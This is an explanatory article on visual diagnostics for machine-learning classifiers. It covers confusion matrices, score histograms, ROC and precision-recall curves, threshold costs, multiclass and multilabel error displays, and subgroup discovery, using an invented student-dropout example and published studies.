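# Visual diagnostics for classifiers: what plots of errors, calibration and feature effects can and cannot show about a model

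## What is exploratory model analysis?

Exploratory model analysis is the open-ended inspection and comparison of fitted predictive models, largely through interactive plots. Analysts do this when a model already produces predictions and someone has to decide whether to use it, repair it or look for another. Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which assign each case to one of a set of classes, such as malignant or benign for a tumour. In *Visualizing statistical models*, Wickham, Cook and Hofmann distinguish the fitted model, whose parameters an algorithm has estimated from data, from the family it belongs to, such as decision trees or neural networks. Someone who knows how decision trees work may still not know what a particular tree does with a particular dataset, and plots can help them find out.

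Suppose a university wants to know, a few weeks into a course, which students are likely to drop out. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The university has the records of earlier students and knows which of them dropped out. Each record holds the student's age, attendance in the first weeks and mark on the first assignment. These input variables of the model are called features. An algorithm fits a classifier to some of these records. For any student, the classifier then returns a score from 0 to 1, which people often read as the probability of the positive class, here dropping out. To turn scores into labels, the university picks a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a student who scores 0.62 is labelled "dropout" and a student who scores 0.31 is labelled "finisher". A university with plenty of tutors might set the threshold at 0.3 instead and contact more students.

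The university also kept the records of 1,000 students out of the fitting so that it could test the model on them, because a flexible model can nearly memorise its training data and still fail on new cases. Of these held-out students, 200 dropped out and 800 finished.

### What one accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the share of held-out cases that a classifier labels correctly. For the dropout model, fairly high accuracy is easy to reach. A rule that labels every student a finisher is right for 800 of 1,000 students, or 80%, but it finds none of the students the university wants to help.

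Two classifiers can both reach 85% accuracy, with 150 errors each, but make different kinds of errors. One misses 120 of the 200 dropouts and raises 30 false alarms, while the other misses 40 dropouts and raises 110 false alarms. A university with two tutors would probably choose differently from one with twenty, but the classifiers' equal accuracy doesn't help either university choose. *A User-based Visual Analytics Workflow for Exploratory Model Analysis* (Cashman, Humayoun and colleagues, 2018) gives a medical example: two models of cancer data can have the same accuracy, but the one with fewer false negatives (sick patients labeled healthy) may be better.

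Accuracy also ignores the scores themselves. If a classifier has a threshold of 0.5, changing every score above it to 0.99 and every other score to 0.01 leaves the labels, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. But a tutor who reads 0.99 as near-certainty could then be wrong far more than 1% of the time.

Another question is how the predictions depend on the features. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) credits the statistician Leo Breiman with bringing the term "Rashomon effect" into modelling in 2001, for the existence of many good models with similar error rates on the same data. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses describe the same event in incompatible ways. In *Performance is not enough* (2023), Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulating 1,000 observations of three input variables, each strongly correlated with the others (0.9), and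 an outcome that depends on the first variable, more weakly on the second, and not at all on the third. They fitted a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest (an average over many trees) and a neural network to these data. On a separate test set, all four explain the same share of the variance in the outcome, 0.729, and have the same typical error, 0.354.

Biecek and his co-authors plotted each model's average prediction against each variable, and the four models differ a good deal. The tree uses only the first variable. The linear model relies on the first two and gives the third, which has no effect in the simulation, a small negative weight. The random forest's prediction rises with all three. In the neural network, the third variable raises the prediction over part of its range and lowers it over another. Anyone using one of these models to learn what drives the outcome would get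 a different answer depending on which one they fit.

The quartet consists of regression models, which predict a quantity, but the argument also applies to classifiers. Biecek and colleagues deliberately made the models' performance match, even controlling the random seeds so that the figures agreed at the third and fourth decimal places. The quartet therefore proves that models with equal performance can behave differently, but it is not evidence of how often they do so in ordinary work.

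### From plots of data to plots of models

The quartet is modelled on one from 1973, when the statistician Francis Anscombe published four datasets with identical summary statistics that look very different when plotted. In the same decade, John Tukey developed exploratory data analysis. He wanted analysts to start by looking at the data, mostly through simple plots, and to find patterns they had not thought to test for. Standard practice at the time was to pose a hypothesis, test it and report a confidence interval.

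As datasets grow, a plot of all the data becomes unreadable, so an analyst needs some computation to reduce the data before plotting it. Visual analytics developed to meet this need. An early definition, the science of analytical reasoning with the help of interactive interfaces, was very broad. The handbook chapter *Visual Analytics* (2010) offers a narrower one, in which the field "combines automated analysis techniques with interactive visualisations" so that people can understand very large and complex datasets and make decisions based on them. The computer sorts, fits and summarises the data, and the person examines the result and asks for another view when something looks odd.

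In that arrangement the model is a tool for understanding the data. Many researchers have gone a small step further and study the model itself. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, surveyed 143 papers from 2016 to 2022 that use visualisation to understand, diagnose or refine machine-learning models, and found that the yearly number was rising.

Plotting a model is harder than plotting data because a dataset is a finite set of points, while a fitted model has a prediction for every possible combination of feature values, including combinations that no case in the data comes near. To plot a classifier, Wickham and colleagues generate many points across the space of features, run the classifier on each one and colour the point by the predicted class. They tried this on 178 wines from three grape varieties. With three features, the plot shows how the classifier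 divides the space, and one variety's region is wrapped tightly around its own data points. With five features, they had to rotate through many two-dimensional views to find informative ones. Real classifiers often have dozens or thousands of features, too many for anyone to look at the whole surface. The practical alternative is to look at something smaller, such as the errors, the scores, or the response to one feature at a time.

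### Two activities with nearly the same name

The phrase "exploratory model analysis" has at least two histories, and a near-twin that shares its abbreviation.

Wickham and colleagues trace the idea of exploratory model analysis to work by Antony Unwin and co-authors in 2003 and by Simon Urbanek in 2004. Eugster and Leisch (2009), in *Exploratory Analysis of Benchmark Experiments*, already use the phrase, abbreviated EMA, for methods of exploring "the space of models". As an example, Wickham and colleagues took 18,221 house sales in New Haven, Connecticut, and fitted all 63 linear models that can be made from six possible predictors of price. Living area had a large positive coefficient in every model that included it. The coefficient for number of bedrooms was positive in some models and negative in others, depending on which other variables the model contained. An analyst who kept only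 the best model would not have seen this variation.

Cashman and colleagues present the term as new, which it was not, but they give it a more specific meaning. They define exploratory model analysis as the process of discovering and selecting models that can make predictions from a given data source. The analyst may start without knowing which variable to predict, let alone what kind of model to use. They contrast two people at a financial firm. A broker explores data to understand the current market and may use models along the way, but the goal is an insight or a decision. A quantitative analyst wants to know what can be predicted from the data the firm collects, and how reliably, and ends up with one or more models to use. Their paper describes a seven-step workflow for the quantitative analyst and a system built to support it.

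A similar term, *explanatory* model analysis, is the title of a 2021 book by Przemysław Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski. The publisher's description divides the work into exploration (extracting the relationships that a model has learned), explanation (finding the key factors behind its decisions) and examination (identifying its weaknesses and evaluating its performance). All three start from an already fitted model.

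The two activities overlap, because choosing between models requires examining them, and examining one model often leads to a decision to fit another. But a thorough search can still end with a model that nobody understands, and an analyst can examine one model closely without learning that a better one was available. The plots in the following sections belong mainly to explanatory model analysis, the examination of a fitted classifier. The sections also discuss choosing between models where plots help with that choice.

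### Semantic validation

*A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) gives one reason to examine a model even if its held-out performance is good: it can be accurate on the whole and still make recommendations that a doctor would recognise at once as badly wrong. The paper proposes *semantic validation*, in which experts in the subject check whether the model's decisions are plausible, given what they know about the problem.

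Their own case shows what such a check can catch. The team spent a year working with the NYU Langone Medical Center on classifiers that predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to the hospital. An admitted patient waits about two hours for a bed, and meanwhile occupies one in the emergency room, so an early forecast is worth having. The first models used only the medications that doctors had ordered, since these are the earliest recorded sign of what will happen. Later the team collected records of 154,580 patients and added the final diagnoses as features. On held-out patients, the AUC of a neural network went from 0.68 to 0.88. (The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, summarises how well the scores separate the two classes: 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect.)

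By that measure the new model was far better. But the team found that its predictions now depended on diagnoses and hardly at all on medications. The model was close to a lookup table of admission rates by diagnosis. Doctors decide on admission at about the time they settle the final diagnosis, so the forecast came too late to save much waiting. Krause and colleagues concluded that the model with medications alone, though statistically weaker, was more useful in practice. The experts knew where it was reliable and could wait for the doctor's decision in other cases.

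No performance figure could have exposed this problem, because the held-out data had the same defect as the training data. This seems to follow from arithmetic alone, without relying on the team's judgement. The claim that the weaker model is more useful has less support, because it comes from a single project, and the doctor and the machine-learning expert who took part in the analysis also co-wrote the paper.

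Plausibility is also a fallible test. An expert may accept a wrong model because it agrees with the expert's own mistaken beliefs, or reject a correct one because it doesn't. When the model and the expert disagree, neither may be at fault. In the hospital project, some patients went home with medications that doctors regard as a strong signal of a serious condition, and the surprise came from how the hospital handled its patients. Krause and colleagues also acknowledge that semantic validation works only where the features mean something to the person looking. A doctor can judge a prediction that depends on an antibiotic, but not one that depends on the brightness of a single pixel.

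### Three families of plot

The plots that analysts use to examine a classifier fall into three families, which correspond to the gaps that accuracy leaves.

| Family | What the plot displays | Question | In the dropout example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Right and wrong labels, by class, score or group | Which cases does the classifier get wrong? | Does it miss students who leave, or flag students who stay? |
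| Calibration | Observed frequency against score | Do the scores match what happens? | Of the students who score about 0.7, do about 70% drop out? |
| Feature effects | Prediction against the value of a feature | How do predictions change with each input? | Does the predicted risk fall as attendance rises? |

None of these plots requires access to the inside of the model. The analyst feeds in cases and looks at the predictions, so the same plot works for a decision tree and a neural network. Plots of errors and calibration compare predictions with outcomes, so they need cases whose true class is known. A feature-effect curve uses only predictions. It can therefore show that a model behaves strangely, but the analyst needs other knowledge to decide whether that behavior is a fault.

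*Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) describes a classifier that predicted disease risk from patients' health records. The researchers plotted its average prediction against blood glucose, expecting risk to rise with glucose. Instead, the curve dipped at the average glucose value, as though an average reading protected the patient. A histogram under the curve showed that most patients had exactly that value. Many of them had never had a glucose test, and the data preparation had filled in the average, which carried no information about their health.

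## Which mistakes does the classifier make?

The university compares the dropout classifier's labels with the outcomes of the 1,000 held-out students. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels 220 students as dropouts. Of these, 140 drop out (true positives) and 80 finish the course (false positives). It labels the other 780 as finishers. Of these, 60 drop out (false negatives) and 720 finish (true negatives). A confusion matrix arranges the four counts by true class and predicted class.

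| | Predicted dropout | Predicted finisher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped out | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Finished | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is (140 + 720) / 1,000, or 86%, not far above the 80% that comes from calling everyone a finisher. Other rates from the same table separate the two kinds of error:

- **Recall**, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of dropouts that the classifier finds: 140 / 200 = 70%.
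- **Precision**, or positive predictive value, is the share of predicted dropouts who really drop out: 140 / 220 = 64%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of finishers for whom the classifier raises a false alarm: 80 / 800 = 10%.

Precision and the false positive rate both depend on the 80 false alarms, and people easily confuse them. More than a third of the calls go to students who would have stayed anyway, but a tutor who hears that the false positive rate is 10% may expect nine out of ten calls to reach a student in trouble.

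The gap widens when the positive class is rarer. Suppose another university uses the classifier with the same recall and false positive rate, but only 5% of its students drop out. Among 1,000 students, the classifier now finds 35 of 50 dropouts and raises 95 false alarms among 950 finishers. Precision falls to 35 / 130, or about 27%. In general, if p is the share of positives,

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

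Accuracy meanwhile rises to 89%, although labelling everyone a finisher would now be 95% accurate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, make the same point with 20 cases. When they change the mix from 10 positives and 10 negatives to 5 and 15, precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33, while accuracy, recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

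This arithmetic assumes that the error rates stay the same, but they may differ between real populations. If the second university has few dropouts because its tutors already help everyone with poor attendance, the remaining dropouts are probably harder to predict, and recall will fall too. The safest remedy is to test the classifier on held-out students from the university that will use it.

### What normalisation does to the picture

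Different errors can stand out in a confusion matrix for the same classifier, depending on how its cells are scaled. Software usually colours the cells by count. In the dropout matrix, this makes the cell for the 720 correctly labelled finishers the darkest, while the cells for the 60 missed dropouts and 80 false alarms are pale and look alike. If the analyst divides each row by its total (row normalisation), the missed dropouts stand out, because they are 30% of all dropouts, while the false alarms are only 10% of all finishers. If the analyst divides each column by its total instead, the false alarms stand out, because they are 36% of the predicted dropouts, while the missed dropouts are only 8% of the predicted finishers.

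Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2022), in *NEO*, point out that the diagonal of a confusion matrix shows each class's recall when the rows are normalised and each class's precision when the columns are normalised. They built Neo, an interactive tool for confusion matrices, after surveying 20 practitioners at Apple. Many of the practitioners checked the matrix for a strong diagonal, which shows that a classifier is mostly right. But large values on the diagonal stretch the colour scale, so the remaining errors become harder to see as the classifier improves. Neo can therefore leave out the diagonal and use the full range of colour for the errors. It also marks empty cells with a small dash to distinguish them from cells with one error.

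Görtler and colleagues normalised the confusion matrix of a model that recognises 13 kinds of interface element in screenshots of mobile apps. Before normalisation, text and icons dominated the colours, with about 42,000 and 18,000 elements, and accuracy looked good for every class. Normalising revealed low recall and low precision for ticked checkboxes, which the model confused with icons. However, in a matrix of percentages, a row of four cases looks as reliable as a row of 40,000, so an analyst who normalises should keep the counts in view.

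### Histograms of the scores

A confusion matrix discards the scores. A dropout who scores 0.49 and a dropout who scores 0.02 each count as one false negative, though a slightly lower threshold would have caught the first and hardly any usable threshold would catch the second. Two histograms on the same 0-to-1 axis, one for students who dropped out and one for those who finished, show the difference. The threshold is a vertical line through both. Dropouts to its left are false negatives, and finishers to its right are false positives.

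The table below gives the counts behind such a plot. The last three columns show the rates when the university sets the threshold at the bottom of each band.

| Score | Dropouts | Finishers | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1 | 44 | 11 | 22% | 1.4% | 80% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 96 | 69 | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 34 | 56 | 87% | 17% | 56% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 18 | 80 | 96% | 27% | 47% |
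| 0 to 0.1 | 8 | 584 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Of the 60 missed dropouts, 34 are near misses, with scores between 0.3 and 0.5. The university could find them by lowering the threshold to 0.3, but this would add 56 false alarms. Another eight score below 0.1, and lowering the threshold far enough to find them would mean contacting almost everyone. To find those eight, the university needs better features or a different model.

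As with the matrix, what the histograms show depends on the scale. If the bars show counts, the bar for the 584 finishers in the lowest band is so tall that the others are hard to see. If they show shares of each class, the dropouts become visible, but the plot no longer shows that finishers outnumber them four to one.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 performance measures and includes this plot among the four items it recommends reporting for a medical classifier in most circumstances. The four are the score distributions for each outcome, the AUC, a calibration plot, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives at a given threshold.

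### Moving the threshold

Each threshold produces its own confusion matrix. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nobody. As the threshold drops past each student's score, the curve moves up by 1/200 if the student dropped out and right by 1/800 if the student finished. It ends at the top right, where the classifier flags everyone. Uninformative scores produce a diagonal line on average, while a good classifier's curve climbs steeply before it turns right.

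For the dropout classifier, the points in the table give an AUC (the area under this curve) of about 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen dropout has a higher score than a randomly chosen finisher about 90% of the time.

A precision-recall curve uses the same confusion matrices but plots precision against recall. Each point on one curve corresponds to exactly one point on the other. The best point is now the top right corner, and uninformative scores give a horizontal baseline at the share of positives. The baseline is 20% for the first university and 5% for the second, so precision-recall curves from populations with different shares of positives are not directly comparable.

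An analyst with only a few points can join them with straight lines on a ROC curve but not on a precision-recall curve. A straight line between the last two rows of the table gives 34% precision at 98% recall. But if the classifier flags the remaining dropouts and finishers in a constant ratio, it has flagged 196 dropouts and 508 finishers at that recall, so precision is only 28%.

### Which curve for a rare class?

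Many people think the precision-recall curve is a better choice than the ROC curve when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier made this case in 2015, arguing that a ROC curve can look reassuring when most of the alarms are false. This happens at the second university, where the ROC curve is identical to the first university's although 95 of the 130 alarms are false.

Van Calster and colleagues reply that nothing about the ROC curve is misleading here. It measures how well the scores separate the classes, and they separate them equally well in both universities. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and work out how the areas under the two curves differ. Let FPR(t) be the false positive rate at threshold t and flagged(t) the share of all cases that score above t. Taking the averages over the scores of the positive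 cases,

ROC area = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [FPR(t) / flagged(t)].

For a given dataset p is constant, so the only difference that depends on the model is the division by flagged(t). The dropout classifier flags 5.5% of students at a threshold of 0.7 and 41% at 0.1, so a given false positive rate counts about seven times as much at 0.7 as at 0.1. McDermott and colleagues also consider a dropout who scores just below a finisher, with nobody in between. Swapping their scores improves the ROC area by the same amount wherever the pair ranks, but it improves the precision-recall area more if the pair is near the top of the ranking.

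So the choice depends on how the university will use the scores, not simply on how rare dropouts are. If two tutors can see only the highest-scoring students, mistakes near the top matter most, and the precision-recall area gives them the most weight. If missing a dropout is the more serious error, the low-scoring dropouts matter most, but the precision-recall area gives them the least weight. Saito and Rehmsmeier were right that someone who looks only at a ROC curve can overlook a collapse in precision, but that doesn't make the area under the precision-recall curve a better way to rank models. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model and found that authors often claim it is better for rare outcomes without a citation, or cite papers that never argued for this.

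The precision-recall area's emphasis on high scores can also favour one group of people over another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, and repeatedly made whichever change to the scores most improved the overall precision-recall area. The group with more positives gained, and in the more realistic version of the simulation the ranking within the other group got worse. Choosing changes by ROC area improved both groups together. On real datasets, they found the predicted pattern where the groups' rates of positives differed widely, and mixed results where the rates were closer.

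The precision-recall curve is also an imprecise estimate when there are few cases and positives are rare, according to *Resolving power* (2023), a comparison of measures that need no threshold. At the second university, a threshold of 0.7 would flag about 11 dropouts and 13 finishers, a precision of 46%. Three more false alarms would lower the precision to 41%, and three fewer would raise it to 52%.

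### The threshold and the costs

Neither curve has the threshold on its axes. A reader can see that a recall of 87% is possible with a false positive rate of 17%, but not which threshold achieves it or which one the university uses. Both curves also depend only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 patients it had an AUC of 0.91. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, the AUC and both curves would stay the same, but no patient would reach the 10% threshold that doctors often use for advanced surgery. Marking the threshold in use on the curve would reveal the problem.

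The ROC curve also doesn't show how harmful each kind of error is, which we need to know to choose the best point on the curve. Suppose the university judges that reaching one real dropout is worth four wasted appointments. For a student with score s, the expected gain from an appointment is 4s and the expected waste is 1 − s, so the appointment is worthwhile when s is above 0.2. This assumes the score is a true probability, which a ROC curve cannot confirm.

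The 10% threshold for ADNEX follows the same logic. It implies that doctors accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting from 19 down to 1.5 unnecessary operations per necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues object to the common shortcut of choosing the threshold that maximises recall minus the false positive rate, because it implicitly places the best threshold at the share of positives, regardless of how much a mistake harms the patient. They also doubt that drawing the two curves adds much to the AUC and a measure of clinical usefulness, though they base this on their own experience, not an experiment.

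### More than two classes

If the university wanted its classifier to distinguish students who drop out, transfer, finish late and finish on time, the classifier could make 12 kinds of mistake instead of two. With ten classes there are 90 kinds, and with a thousand there are 999,000. A confusion matrix has a cell for each kind, but the cells get smaller as the number of classes grows, and the matrix still doesn't show the classifier's scores.

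In *Visual Methods for Analyzing Probabilistic Classification Data*, Alsallakh, Hanbury and colleagues (2014) designed the confusion wheel to show a classifier's scores as well as its errors. Each class occupies one sector of a ring. Within the sector, a histogram runs from low scores at the inner edge to high scores at the outer edge, with different colours for true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Chords across the ring connect classes that the classifier confuses. In a wheel for handwritten digits, the thickness of the chord between 1 and 7 represents the number of 7s mistaken for 1s at the "1" end, and the number of 1s mistaken for 7s at the "7" end. A tapered chord means that the confusion is mostly in one direction.

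Alsallakh and colleagues tested the design on 10,992 handwritten digits. They calculated that about 8.3% more of the digits would be classified correctly if the classifier's second guess could replace its first when the first was wrong, while another 11.3% offered little hope of improvement. They concede that a matrix, which would lump these errors together, shows the amounts of confusion more accurately than the chords do. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) adds that bending histograms into a ring distorts them.

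*Squares*, by Ren, Amershi and colleagues, can show every case as a small box and does not use the ring. The box's colour shows the class, and its fill is solid if the classifier got the case right and striped if it got it wrong. The boxes are stacked by score, so each class forms a histogram of individual cases, and a line traces a case's scores across all the classes. To save space, the analyst can collapse a class into plain stacks. In a controlled study by Ren and colleagues, practitioners assessed performance faster and more accurately with Squares than with a confusion matrix. But every class needs its own colour, which becomes impractical as the number of classes grows.

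*ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) adds time to the confusion matrix by replacing the number in each cell with a small chart of how often the classifier made that mistake at successive stages of training. The chart can be a set of lines or a stack of coloured strips, where stronger colour means more errors. Each line or strip represents one model or dataset. Class names replace the counts of correct cases on the diagonal, so those counts don't obscure the errors. An extra column shows the false negatives for each class, and an extra row shows the false positives.

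One example compared an image classifier's errors on a standard test set with its errors on a newer set of similar pictures. Overall accuracy was lower on the newer set, and the matrix showed that much of the drop came from one pair of classes. Throughout training, the classifier confused cars and trucks about twice as often on the newer set as on the standard one. A single matrix from the end of training could have shown the confusion, but not that it persisted throughout training. The design works comfortably with up to about 15 classes and is usable with up to about 20. It doesn't show scores or individual cases.

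### Nested and multiple labels

Larger sets of classes often form a hierarchy. For example, oranges and lemons are citrus fruits, and citrus fruits are fruits. Neo lets the analyst collapse oranges and lemons into one citrus class by adding up their rows and columns. Oranges that the classifier mistook for lemons then move onto the diagonal and count as correct. The collapsed matrix can look almost perfect even if the classifier cannot tell oranges from lemons, and whether that matters depends on what the classifier is used for.

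The analyst can also expand a single branch. Görtler and colleagues did this for a classifier with 1,000 image classes and found that it did worse on shores than on most other landforms. It sometimes confused lakesides with seasides, and it also confused both with sandbars and promontories. Those two classes belong to different branches, so someone who had opened only the shore branch would have missed these errors.

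A case can have several labels at once, as when a fruit is both an apple and sweet. With three fruits and three tastes, there are nine possible true combinations and nine possible predictions, so the full matrix has 81 cells. Neo offers three ways to reduce it. The analyst can ignore taste and add up the fruit errors, look at the taste errors for apples only, or place a small taste matrix inside each cell of the fruit matrix.

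Adding more labels soon makes any matrix unwieldy. Doknic, Möller and Kralj (2025) worked with 816 sound recordings that could each carry any of seven labels, such as "child" or "percussive". When they treated each combination that occurred as a class, they got an 80-by-80 matrix. Their tool, MLMC, instead counts true and false positives and negatives for each label separately. Bars show each label's F1 score, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. A scatterplot of precision against recall shows whether a low score comes from missed labels or from false ones. The separate counts don't show which label the classifier gave in place of the right one, so MLMC also has a dot chart that sets the true labels of a single case beside each classifier's predictions. A grid of similarities shows how far the classifiers agree with each other and with the true labels.

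In an example with 256 photographs, which predictions were best depended on the measure. Volunteers had voted on which labels fitted each picture, and Doknic and colleagues generated three sets of predictions by requiring agreement above 0.25, 0.5 or 0.9. Raising the threshold increased precision and lowered recall. The middle threshold had the best F1 score, 70%, but gave each picture more than twice as many labels as it should have had. The highest threshold had a slightly better average overlap with each picture's true labels, 58% against 56%.

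The F1 score is also a questionable basis for the choice if one error is worse than the other, because it weights precision and recall equally. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their tests. A model with wrong probabilities can get a higher F1 than one with the correct probabilities, and the score neither measures only statistical performance nor properly accounts for the consequences of each kind of error.

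## Where do the errors concentrate, and could it be chance?

The dropout classifier mislabels 140 of the 1,000 held-out students, or 14%, but neither this rate nor the confusion matrix shows which students they are. Suppose that 150 of the students study part-time, and that the classifier mislabels 36 of them (24%) but only 104 of the other 850 (12%).

Part-time students are a subgroup, a set of cases defined by feature values, which much of the research calls a slice. An analyst usually has far too many possible subgroups to check by hand and needs a way to choose. One approach groups cases by the features the classifier relied on. Another uses an algorithm to search for subgroups with high error rates. Either way, the analyst looks at the worst of many subgroups, and some subgroup will have the highest error rate even if the errors fall at random.

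### From all outcomes to single cases

Krause and colleagues used three linked displays to examine classifiers that predicted which emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. The first display shows a histogram of the scores, a confusion matrix and a ROC curve for all the outcomes. If errors concentrate at certain scores, the analyst can select those cases and send them to the next display.

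The second display groups the cases by their *explanation*, the smallest set of features whose removal flips the label. If v is a case, L(v) its predicted label and e a set of its features, the explanation is the smallest e for which

L(v − e) ≠ L(v).

Each feature in the hospital data records whether the patient received a particular medication, so removing a feature means scoring the patient as if the doctor had never ordered that drug. The algorithm removes the drug that changes the score most, then the next, until the label flips. It then restores any drug whose removal was unnecessary. If the label never flips, the patient's whole list of drugs counts as the explanation. Because the algorithm always removes the drug that changes the score most, it can miss a smaller set that would also flip the label.

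The same procedure would work for the dropout classifier if its features were yes-or-no flags. A student might have a score of 0.72 and flags for a missed week, a late assignment and part-time study. Removing the missed-week flag lowers the score to 0.55, and removing the late-assignment flag as well lowers it to 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5. The explanation is "missed a week, late assignment". The display groups all students with that explanation and shows how many the classifier got right and wrong.

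The third display is a matrix with a row for each case in a group and a column for each feature. The analyst can compare cases that have the same explanation but different outcomes, and look for features that differ between them.

### What the hospital team found

Krause and colleagues began with a neural network with an AUC of 0.80 and 5,980 patients, 28% of whom doctors had admitted. The most common explanation, sodium chloride (a saline drip) alone, covered 313 patients. Doctors had admitted 99 of them, and the classifier missed 93 of those. In the third display, the team saw that the classifier predicted admission for patients given saline with other drugs and discharge for patients given only saline.

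The second display uses an odds ratio to show whether an explanation is associated with admission. The ratio is the odds of admission in the group divided by the odds among the other patients, so 1 means no difference. For saline, the team's counts give about 1.2, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 1.6, which includes 1, so saline is a poor predictor of admission. This made medical sense, since doctors mostly use saline to support other treatment. The antibiotic vancomycin was a much better predictor, with 136 of 185 patients admitted.

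Another group of 25 patients had received two drugs for lung disease. The classifier predicted discharge for all of them, but doctors had admitted seven. These patients had no other medications on record, so no classifier with the same features could have told the seven from the rest. Because of cases like these, the team collected more data and added the final diagnoses, which produced the near lookup table described earlier.

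The new data had a different problem, which explains the low AUC of 0.68 with medications alone. The histogram showed a huge number of patients with the same score. The second display showed that this was because 62,776 patients, about half of the test set, had no medication on record. The classifier predicted discharge for all of them, although doctors had admitted 11,394. The team suspected a recording error. The first dataset had contained no such patients, and when the team removed them from the new one, the AUC returned to 0.80.

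Chance cannot explain 11,394 errors at one score, but it can strongly affect the rate in a group of 25. Krause and colleagues concluded that admission did not depend on the two lung drugs, because seven in 25 matches the overall rate of 28%, and they expected the rate to stay about the same with more patients. But seven in 25 is compatible with any true rate from about 12% to 49%. The display draws an interval for each odds ratio and colours the interval red if it includes 1. However, a 95% interval is meant for a group chosen in advance, and here the analyst scans a long list sorted with the most striking groups first.

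The method works only with yes-or-no features, most of which must be "no" for any one case. Computing the explanations can take hours, even for a small dataset.

### Automated subgroup search

An algorithm can also search for subgroups directly. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a tool called Slice Finder that does this for data in tables. It first cuts numeric features into ranges, so that age becomes "20 to 29", "30 to 39" and so on. It then takes each subgroup defined by one condition, such as "part-time", and compares the average loss inside it with the average loss among all other cases. (The loss measures how far a score is from the true class.) A subgroup counts as a problem if the difference is statistically significant and also large, as measured by the effect size

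√2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside).

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If we count each error as a loss of 1 and each correct label as 0, the effect size for part-time students is about 0.31. When a subgroup doesn't qualify as a problem, Slice Finder adds a second condition, such as "part-time and aged 30 to 39", then a third. It doesn't subdivide problem subgroups, because their subsets would be smaller and harder to describe.

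Chung and colleagues tried Slice Finder on a classifier that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The largest problem subgroup was married people, with 14,065 cases and an effect size of 0.58. The next two were husbands and wives, so the first three results were largely one finding. Nobody knows all the real weaknesses of a classifier, so the team measured Slice Finder's accuracy by planting problems, scrambling the labels in random subgroups. Its search recovered the planted subgroups better than a decision tree did, and far better than clustering similar cases. The team left a user study for later.

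A full search soon becomes too slow. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) point out in *Divisi* that 100 yes-or-no features produce more than 1.3 million subgroups with up to three conditions. Their tool picks 100 cases at random by default and considers only subgroups that contain at least one of them. A subgroup that makes up 5% of the data has a 99% chance of containing at least one of the 100 cases, however large the dataset is, but a subgroup that makes up 1% has only a 63% chance.

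Photographs have no columns such as "part-time" or "married" to group them by, so a slice discovery algorithm typically turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar pictures get similar embeddings. The algorithm then looks for clusters with many errors. It returns a set of pictures without a description, and a person has to work out what they have in common.

### Do people describe the problem correctly?

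Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (*Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 2023) tested whether people can do this. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of pictures in which the model often missed the object. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more groups by sampling the model's errors at random.

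Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 20 pictures for each of 12 groups, without knowing where the groups came from. For each group, they wrote down where they thought the model did badly, for example on "broccoli on pizza", which gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers then gathered other pictures that fitted each description and ran the model on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these pictures than on typical pictures of the same object. They found too few matching pictures for 44 hypotheses, which left 136.

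| Source of the pictures | Correct hypotheses | Pictures that fitted the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong. A company that acted on a wrong hypothesis might pay for more pictures of broccoli on pizza when the model already does as well on them as on other pictures of broccoli.

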